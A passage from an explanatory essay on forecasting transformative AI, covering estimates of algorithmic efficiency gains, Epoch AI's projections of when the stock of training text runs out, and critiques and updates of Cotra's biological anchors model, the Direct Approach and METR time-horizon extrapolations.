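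One reader replied that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The reader conceded the point but also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, and that reasoning models shift compute from training to use.

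Scher and the reader ended up fairly close. Scher's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. He predicted that by September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute, while the reader predicted about a thirteenth. Both thought an estimate of 3x was too low for catching up.

The data that Mertens and colleagues collected can produce almost the whole range of published estimates, depending on the question:

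| What the calculation compares | Total gain | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency of all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5x | 3.4x |
| Least compute for a fixed score, major developers | 50x | 6x |
| Least compute for the same score, all developers | 8,000x | 60x |

The yearly figures in the last two rows assume that the fall took the full 26 months from January 2023, when a model first reached the score, to the end of the data. The last row probably overstates progress, because picking the model with the lowest compute estimate out of several hundred favours models with underestimated compute.

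At the frontier, by contrast, the best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and compute accounted for 88% of GPT-4.5's performance in the team's breakdown. Better methods had done far more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to produce new ones.

### What counts as an algorithm

Most of these estimates credit algorithms with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that this is misleading because much of that improvement comes from better training data.

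Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models on combinations of seven published recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is a third of the product of the two separate factors. The MIT experiments found a similar shortfall.

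They offer several reasons why their rate is below 3x. The training runs were small, the tests were easy, and they didn't try new tokenizers or synthetic data. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If so, the benefit of better data may shrink with scale while the benefit of the transformer grows.

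Estimates also differ in whether they include distilled models, which developers train on the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. But it needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't produce the first model at a new level of capability. Scher includes distilled models because they are part of how developers catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate of about 6x a year, and including them lowers the estimate to about 5x. Companies often don't disclose which models are distilled, so the main estimate may still include some.

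Post-training has a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. The 2024 study and both sets of experiments leave out such gains. Benchmark studies include at least some of them, but usually don't count the compute used for post-training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-2. A program called nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The post suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and tuning the code to the hardware 2.5. These are guesses by someone who says they have no experience training language models. If they are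 right, algorithmic progress was 1.3x a year if it includes only learning algorithms, or 1.9x if it also includes better data and code tuning.

The same post suggests that Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4x a year may count some gains twice. When a company enlarges its cluster, utilization may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Restoring it makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but a compute estimate that assumes 60% utilization already includes that gain.

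Two estimates can also agree by coincidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2x a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That is close to the 2024 study's figure of 2.7x a year for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation, which the training figure is not meant to measure.

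### Which estimate would suit Cotra's model

Catch-up estimates are unsuitable for Cotra's model because no transformative system exists for anyone to copy.

The MIT breakdown is more relevant, but most of the gain it identifies came from the transformer, which was already three years old in 2020, the base year for Cotra's algorithmic forecast. The remaining gains, from 2020 to 2023, are 3.7x from Chinchilla and at most 2.6x from everything else. Multiplied together, they amount to no more than about 2.1x a year, and over half of that came from Chinchilla's correction of one mistake in how developers divided their compute. The breakdown also omits better data, which contributed the most in Patel and Han's experiment.

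The estimate of 6x a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the closest in definition. It is based on the most capable models, with an attempt to exclude distilled ones, and includes gains from better data and some post-training. But its range runs from no progress to 50x, and it assumes the same rate at every scale. The worked example requires 1e33 FLOP, two million times the training compute of Grok 4, so even a weak dependence on scale could change the answer by orders of magnitude.

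These estimates suggest that Cotra's rates of 1.2x to 1.4x a year were too slow, since even the small-scale experiments found faster progress. But using any of them in her formula requires a judgement about how well it applies to transformative AI. Epoch AI's later forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, also requires this judgement. It starts with Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image classifiers and adjusts it for transformative AI using a "domain transfer multiplier", much as Cotra adjusted her own rate.

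## The stock of training data

Cotra's formula puts no limit on the amount of training text available. This omission was reasonable in 2020 because developers were using most of their extra compute to make models larger. GPT-3, for instance, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that training large models on relatively little data was a poor use of compute. Its Chinchilla model outperformed its earlier Gopher using about the same amount of compute, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. DeepMind had built Chinchilla to test a new scaling law, under which parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute should come with ten times as much data.

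If the supply of text is finite, that limit could eventually stop the growth in training compute. The essay "Chinchilla's wild implications" argued that data would soon become the bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* cites it as background to Epoch's own attempt to estimate when the data would run out.

### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text and how many images existed, projected how fast training sets would grow, and calculated when training sets would be as large as the stock of text and images.

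They combined several rough models to estimate the stock of text in general, which they called low-quality. One multiplied the number of internet users by 10,000 to 100,000 words per person per year. Another multiplied tens of billions of websites by 500 to 50,000 words each, which gives 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion words. Others started from recorded speech, from popular platforms such as Twitter and YouTube, and from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages.

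"Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of high-quality text by starting with sources that could be counted. Some 170 million scientific papers of 6,000 words each come to about a trillion words. Books added 0.6 to 1.8 trillion and computer code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. The paper then assumed that these three sources made up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, because that was their share of existing training sets, and arrived at about 10 trillion tokens. This assumption was the weak step, since developers choose the mix in a training set, and that mix is little evidence of how much good web text exists.

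The paper estimated the stock of images by counting each usable second of YouTube video as one image and adding the photos people share on social media. The stock was between 1 trillion and 10 trillion images and growing about 8% a year, according to *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of the paper. The largest image datasets held around a billion images.

They projected demand for data in two ways. The first extrapolated the past growth of training sets. Epoch had earlier found that the largest text datasets grew 1.7x a year, from 100,000 words in 1992 to a trillion in 2022, and that image datasets grew about 1.3x a year. The second used scaling laws to calculate the optimal amount of data for the training compute that Epoch forecast.

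| Stock | Year used up, from past dataset growth | Year used up, from compute | Date in Epoch's 2022 impact report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) | 2040 |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) | 2046 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. The impact report gave one date for each stock, choosing the later one in both cases where the two projections disagreed. Its 2040 date therefore comes from the compute projection, and its 2046 date from the projection based on past dataset growth. The paper more cautiously concluded that high-quality text would run out by 2026, language data as a whole between 2030 and 2040, and images between 2030 and 2060.

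*Will we run out of ML data?* gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Unlabelled data had never been scarce before, so the team thought researchers had probably overlooked many easy ways to use it more efficiently.

The 2024 date was repeated more widely than that caveat. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Stanford's AI Index repeated the date in April 2024. By then, Epoch had changed its mind and believed there was enough text for another five or six years.

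### Why the estimate rose thirtyfold

In June 2024 the team published a revised version of the paper, which started from the web:

**tokens on the indexed web = pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token**

Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages, with an uncertainty interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Multiplying out these central values gives 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which also accounts for the uncertainty in each value, gives a median of 510 trillion.

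| Stock in 2024 | Tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | n/a |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | n/a |

Much of the indexed web is low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then multiplied by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Using the geometric mean of each range gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens, the figure in the paper's main chart. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the accompanying summary, rounds the stock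 to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct, and the rest come from counting the same text more than once.

Two experimental results had changed the team's mind. In one, from 2023, another group carefully filtered Common Crawl into a 5-trillion-token dataset, and models trained on it did better than models trained on curated collections. This meant there was much more good web text than the 2022 method had assumed, which raised the estimate about fivefold.

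The other result came from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted a scaling law to models trained on the same data several times. Repetition helped, but each further pass helped less. Combined with adding computer code, it could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the supply of text. The law implied that repeating a dataset could make it worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. Epoch AI attributes a further factor of 2 to 5 to this finding. Together, the two changes raise the original 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

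The team found that the training sets of about 80 language models released since 2010 had grown 2.4x a year. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. The team combined this trend with a projection from compute and got a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Growth in the web hardly affects the date. The team assumed that the stock grows between 0% and 10% a year. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% for a decade would add 0.4 orders of magnitude, which a year of growth in training sets would use up. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private data, but using all of it would postpone the date by only about a year and a half and would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. No single company has access to more than part of this data.

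### From a training run to its share of the stock

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model has one parameter for every 20 tokens, so training compute is 6 × tokens × tokens ÷ 20. Rearranging gives:

**tokens needed = √(training compute ÷ 0.3)**

Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP. Dividing by 0.3 gives 1.67e27, whose square root is 4.1e13. A developer following the scaling law with that much compute would therefore train a model of 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, or 14% of the stock. (xAI may have divided its compute quite differently.)

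| Training run | Compute | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute as Grok 4 | 5e26 FLOP | 41 trillion | 14% |
| Run that uses the whole stock | 2.7e28 FLOP | 300 trillion | 100% |
| Run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 | 2e29 FLOP | 820 trillion | 270% |
| 2038 run in the worked example of Cotra's model | 1.3e31 FLOP | 6,500 trillion | 2,200% |

The last row uses the actual FLOP that the 2038 budget would buy, without counting gains from better algorithms. Even that run would need about 22 times as much text as the team thought was available.

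Companies often train a smaller model on more tokens than the recommended ratio, which Epoch AI calls overtraining. The model performs slightly worse for the same training compute but is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, ten times the recommended number for its size. For a fixed amount of training compute, overtraining by a factor of ten multiplies the tokens needed by √10, so a run the size of Grok 4 would need 130 trillion, or 43% of the stock. Epoch AI estimated that overtraining by as much as a factor of 100 could be profitable. At that factor, the largest runs would use up the stock by 2025, compared with 2027 at a factor of five.

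A developer who runs short of text can keep enlarging the model without adding data. This does not reduce the loss caused by too little data, and Epoch AI estimated that the gain levels off after the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude more compute.

### Larger datasets and substitutes for text

The largest known text datasets grew at the projected rate for one more year. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 2.4 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. Another year of growth at that rate would have raised the record to 86 trillion, but developers have disclosed no larger text dataset since Qwen3's. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion.

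A few larger figures are hard to compare with these. MiniMax says it can now scale its training data to on the order of 100 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA describes the training data for MiniMax's M3 model as a mixture of text, images and video. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller model OpenAI released on the same day, which makes the first number doubtful. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, but the *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* quotes Meta's figure of about 40 trillion.

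It isn't clear why the published figures have levelled off. Scarcity may be part of the reason, since a dataset of 36 trillion tokens already contains about a third of the distinct usable text that Epoch's estimate implies, and no company can obtain all of that text. But most of these models are mixture-of-experts designs that took little compute. Qwen3 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so it trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter. The recommended ratio is 20, though that is for dense networks, so the comparison is loose. Its developers had little reason to want more text for a model of that size. The companies with the largest training runs mostly don't disclose their datasets.

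Some developers now supplement human writing with synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated. NVIDIA reports that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a dataset based on Common Crawl, are synthetic. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used only human-generated data in pre-training. It also avoided training on the outputs of other models because it considered abilities learned by imitation too fragile for the long reinforcement learning that followed, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a blogger's summary of the company's report.

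When Epoch AI revised its forecast in 2024, it considered synthetic data reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check an answer by comparing it with a known answer or running tests on the code. In reinforcement learning, the program can mark the model's attempts without anyone writing out full solutions beforehand. Training is then limited by the supply of good problems, reliable checks and compute to generate attempts.

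Developers have been extending this to work that is harder to grade. MiniMax built simulated users who change their requirements and give feedback, to train its model on long programming sessions. DeepSeek added records of AI agents carrying out tasks to its pre-training data. But reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained on human text, and it is hard to apply where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

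Better methods may also reduce the amount of text a model needs. Villalobos and colleagues noted that algorithmic progress in language models, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, had been almost exactly as fast as the growth of training sets. They didn't know how much of that progress came from learning more from each token, but if all of it had, it would have cancelled the growth in demand. Researchers are still studying how much repetition is worth. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, which finds that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. If the same were true of language models, Epoch's cap of five could be too low.

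### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 forecast underestimated the supply of high-quality text but was roughly right about demand. In April 2024, the year the team had predicted, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded the estimated stock of 10 trillion, and developers then used even larger datasets. The dates forecast for low-quality text and images are still too far off to judge.

The 2024 forecast could still prove correct, because its interval has only just begun. If the largest text datasets resumed growing 2.4x a year in late 2026, starting from 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2029. That is close to the forecast's median of 2028, but the published datasets show little sign that such growth will resume soon.

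The date has nevertheless become less informative about AI progress. In 2022, when a better language model usually meant a larger one trained on more text, running out of text would have been a serious obstacle. Developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer, neither of which uses up the stock. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would still need nearly three times the estimated supply if it relied on human writing alone, though Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before data did.

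Some kinds of text may also run short long before the total stock does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical and mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English as already scarce. An estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the whole web doesn't measure how much of that text would help a model learn medicine.

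## The training requirement that no dataset could measure

Researchers can collect data on chips, prices and web pages, but the other half of Cotra's model, the training requirement, concerns a system that nobody has built. Even if someone trained that system, the run would show only that its compute was enough, since a better-designed run might have needed less.

### How the anchors produce a number

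For four of her six anchors, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the third part of her draft report, uses the same formula:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points**

Cotra set the first factor at 1e16, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient than nature's. The second factor is the effective horizon. The third is the number of data points needed, which she estimated from trends in existing networks to be about 1,700 × P^0.8 for a network with P parameters.

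In the three neural-network anchors, the network has about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and therefore needs about 6.5e14 data points. If each data point lasts nine hours (32,000 seconds), training takes 1e16 FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × 6.5e14 data points, or 2e35 FLOP. Cotra's simulation, which drew each factor from a wide range, gave a lower median of 3e34 FLOP for this case.

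| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation over 32 years (1e24 FLOP), times about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, one per byte of the human genome, and data points of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
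| Long horizon | Data points of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, for 600 million years | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | n/a | 10% |

The horizon might have to be long. Cotra suspected that people can learn a new job quickly because evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. A model that has to learn as efficiently might need feedback over similar periods. But a shorter horizon might be enough if human reviewers rewarded good intermediate steps, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

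The weights are Cotra's judgement too. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work, but could see how someone else might put that chance at a third. The combined distribution has thin tails that reach down to 1e24 FLOP and up to 1e50, according to Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

### What a training run can rule out

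Data can rule out the low end of this range. The largest training run Cotra considered in 2020, AlphaStar's, used about 1e23 FLOP and had not transformed the economy, so she set the probability of any lower requirement to zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for higher requirements, because companies could have spent far more than AlphaStar's $1 million if they had expected to get a transformative model. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others.

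Grok 4, at roughly 5e26 FLOP, allows a similar update, but its value in 2020 terms depends on five years of algorithmic progress.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4's compute in 2020 terms | Anchors whose median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26x (requirements halve every 3 years) | 3.2x | 1.6e27 FLOP | None |
| 3x | 243x | 1.2e29 FLOP | Lifetime |
| 6x | 7,800x | 3.9e30 FLOP | Lifetime |
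| 10x | 100,000x | 5e31 FLOP | Lifetime and short horizon |

The first rate is in the middle of Cotra's range, the third is the main estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the last is Anson Ho's guess. The level that Grok 4 tested differs by 4.5 orders of magnitude between the first rate and the last, so the observation about the requirement is only as reliable as the disputed estimate of algorithmic progress.

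The lack of a transformative model also reveals less about runs far above the current largest than it did in 2020. AlphaStar cost so little that a company could have paid for a run a thousand times larger. Grok 4 probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the lack of a transformative model trained with a thousand times its compute is very weak evidence that such a run would fall short.

### Why Grok 4 is weak evidence

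A run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out only its own design at that scale. Cotra's requirement is the least compute that would be enough to train a transformative model if researchers spent two to five years designing the training method. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, describes a network with 3e14 parameters that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. xAI did not train Grok 4 to meet those conditions. Even if the run was worth 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, a different network or different tasks might have achieved much more with the same compute.

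There is also a delay between training a model and seeing its effect on economic growth.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks observation has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor. He cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time it takes a person. AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they haven't transformed the economy.

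This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the length of a data point in training, and a model trained on short data points may learn to do long tasks. She listed that as one way the short-horizon anchor could be right. The progress of language models, which do most of their learning one token at a time, is if anything weak evidence for it.

Smaller experiments can be more informative when two anchors predict different results. Cotra considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. She assumed this would need a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain. By the neural-network formula, training it would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. But mice have about as much DNA as humans, and if the genome determined the number of data points, training would cost only $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had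 tried to achieve such fast learning without much success, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

There was also some evidence that the high end, the evolution anchor, was too high. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's training used less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny early jellyfish, but it could beat most people at StarCraft. StarCraft may be a poor guide, though, to how hard other abilities are to train.

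### What happens to the remaining probability

Ruling out part of the distribution means rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose a run excludes the lower half of the short-horizon anchor and nothing else. That removes 10 percentage points and leaves 90, so every remaining probability is divided by 0.9. The short-horizon anchor's weight falls from 20% to 11%, and the medium-horizon anchor's rises from 30% to 33%. A 40% chance that 1e33 FLOP would be enough falls to (40 − 10) ÷ 90, or 33%.

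If one instead rescales each anchor separately and keeps the old weights, the short-horizon anchor still has a 20% weight after half of its probability has been ruled out. Cotra knew this and lowered her weights for the anchors that had lost probability, though by judgement.

A sharp cut-off is also unrealistic because the probability jumps from zero just below the largest run to its full rescaled value just above it, as Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Anyone who learned that 1e25 FLOP was far too little would also doubt that 2e25 was enough. Barnett and Besiroglu found no principled way to decide how far this doubt should extend. Instead, they assumed that the chance of transformative AI arriving in any period rises as a power of the FLOP in the largest run, and updated that relationship on each past run that had failed to produce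 transformative AI. The amount of smoothing was still a free choice.

All these methods record only whether a run produced transformative AI. A model that can do a day's programming and one that can barely write a sentence count equally as failures, and each failure moves the forecast later. Two later attempts to replace the anchors take into account what the models can do.

### The Direct Approach

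Barnett and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, objected that models like Cotra's make no predictions about intermediate stages, so nobody can check them against past data. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even over a long text. They assume, for example, that a model whose papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's must be at least as competent as the scientist.

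The method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which a model's loss approaches a floor but never reaches it. In information theory, the excess above the floor is the average amount of evidence that a perfect judge gets from each token about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

The judge starts at even odds and reads until 90% confident, which means odds of nine to one. On a logarithmic scale, that takes ln 9, or 2.2 units of evidence. Since the judge ends up on the wrong side a tenth of the time, the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Human experts miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide their rate of learning by a constant "slowdown" factor:

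**tokens needed to tell them apart ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ excess loss**

If a model's excess loss is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 176 tokens. An expert who learns 50 times more slowly needs 8,800, roughly the length of a scientific paper.

The compute requirement is calculated by choosing the length of text the model has to sustain, working out the excess loss this allows, and reading the compute off the scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch AI to estimate the two unknowns, the text length and the slowdown. The central estimates were about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53, so the excess loss has to be about 0.0045. With the constants published for Chinchilla, that takes about 1e35 FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

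The result is very sensitive to both guesses. Under the Chinchilla law, reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so a tenfold error in the length or the slowdown changes the requirement by that much. The colleagues' ranges for the two inputs imply a 90% interval about 23 orders of magnitude wide, before any update on past runs. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's model for a spread of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

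They have two plausible ways to narrow their estimate. Researchers could measure the slowdown by paying volunteers to read text one word at a time and say when they were 90% sure who wrote it. They could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the predicted compute with what developers needed. Neither test had been run when the paper was published.

The method extrapolates the law to 1e35 FLOP, about 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training run. The law also describes only one kind of model trained on one dataset. A model could match typical web text without matching the research that a transformative system would have to do, and the method would then set the requirement too low.

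The more familiar objection is that it sets the requirement too high, because a model can be extremely competent without imitating people. A Go program that beats every human plays in a recognisably different way from people. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post explaining the method, accepts this and treats the result as an upper bound.

The 2022 tournament forecasters whose views Hadshar compared with Cotra's probably wouldn't have accepted the method. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that putting their forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's interactive version still implies transformative AI by 2070. The forecasters had given that outcome less than a 20% chance. Their disagreement must therefore be largely about the training requirement itself, or about whether meeting it would be enough.

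### Reading the requirement off a trend in abilities

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the team behind the scenario AI 2027, bases the training requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do programming tasks that the model completes in 80% of attempts. The team chooses the horizon at which AI could do all of an AI company's coding, then extrapolates how the horizon grows with effective compute to estimate how much is required to reach it.

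Suppose the best model can do tasks that take one working day, and its horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples. If full automation requires a horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours, the horizon has to double 4.4 times, which takes about 130 times as much effective compute.

The main guess is how long a horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether it is a month or 100 years, a 1,200-fold difference, or about ten doublings. At the recent pace of about one doubling every four months, that would take less than three and a half years. An equally large error in Cotra's horizon would move her date by eight years, because compute grows much more slowly in her model.

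But the advantage depends on the trend continuing. The team expects each doubling to take less additional compute than the one before, since AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings instead, his date for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. He also worried that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because finding people to complete ever longer tasks gets so expensive.

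The milestone is also narrower than Cotra's. A system that automates coding would not necessarily transform the economy, and the team describes its translation from AI research skills to general abilities as very rough. The team has replaced a guess about brains with one about how programming tests relate to everything else, but new models provide evidence about the new guess every few months.

### Whether the brain tells us anything

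Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that Cotra's anchors were uninformative because brains and computers use computation differently. The first system with human-level intelligence might not even have the quantities in her formula, such as a number of parameters to train. Knowing how much computation a brain performs doesn't tell us what a given amount will produce in a machine. He thought the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same mistake in 1988, when he used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

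Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes these objections at length and answers that the report was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. By the time somebody can afford an extremely wasteful way of building transformative AI, somebody will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper one. The anchors therefore only have to describe a method that would work, even if developers end up using a different one.

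Yudkowsky had anticipated this and doubted that the wasteful method would work at all. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. That guess looks poor now. Developers have changed training a great deal since GPT-3, but the scaling laws have mostly held, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and no entirely new approach has replaced deep learning. This makes it more likely that some amount of compute is enough, but it doesn't show how much.

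Karnofsky's defence of the report as an upper bound is also limited. An upper bound can persuade someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away, and Barnett agreed that the report was a useful reply to such people. Karnofsky conceded that it can't persuade someone who expects transformative AI in ten years to expect it in thirty instead. But Cotra recommended treating her probabilities as a rough central estimate, because she thought the reasons they might be too low roughly balanced the reasons they might be too high. A central estimate depends on the position of each anchor, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to it.

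In his 2026 defence, Alexander argues that the errors in the anchors cancelled out. He considers the medium-horizon anchor the most plausible, and finds that using it alone barely changes the forecast. He blames the late date mainly on the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra used.

The arithmetic is right, but the result follows from the weights she chose. She gave a combined weight of 35% to the anchors below the medium-horizon one, and another 35% to the anchors above it and the "none of these" case together. The combined median, about 2e34 FLOP, was therefore bound to fall close to the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34, whether or not either figure is near the true requirement.

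Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters when AI has twelve orders of magnitude to cross. Yet the medians of the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which would take 19 years to cross at the rate in the worked example. He concedes that Cotra may have been lucky with her anchors and says it is still hard to tell.

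## What happens when measured values are put into the model

Cotra published her spreadsheet with her report, so anyone who disagreed with an input could change it and see the new forecast date. Over the next six years several people did, including Cotra. Their median forecasts range from about 2030 to about 2090. Most changed some inputs to match data and others to match their own judgement, which makes it hard to tell how much of each shift came from the measurements.

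### Barnett's objections

In February 2022, Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that Cotra's forecast was too narrow and too early. He objected that she had entered a single value for each affordability trend, so the forecast's range of dates did not reflect her uncertainty about them. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than she did, citing the Median Group's halving time of about 3.5 years for the previous decade and slowing improvement in the fastest supercomputers.

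The worked example reaches 1e33 FLOP in 2038. Slower hardware progress, with a halving time of 3.5 years, delays that by just over a year. Uncertainty about the growth of effective compute matters more. The example assumes growth of 0.37 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, but if 0.20 and 0.54 are just as plausible, the date could be 2050 or 2034.

Barnett emphasised the later dates, but a reader pointed out that extra uncertainty also makes earlier ones more likely, so Barnett should have raised his probability for the years before 2030. Barnett gave no new median. Before 2020 he had thought AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report hadn't changed his mind much.

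He also suggested caution about algorithmic progress, since it may depend on hardware. Later measurements went against his views on both, as hardware improved at Cotra's rate and algorithms improved faster than she had assumed.

### Cotra's update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers, because this would lead to the more general system much sooner.

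This also made a short effective horizon more plausible. She had expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, but a model that writes code for AI research might not need to. She gave explicit weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of about one second, whereas her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds.

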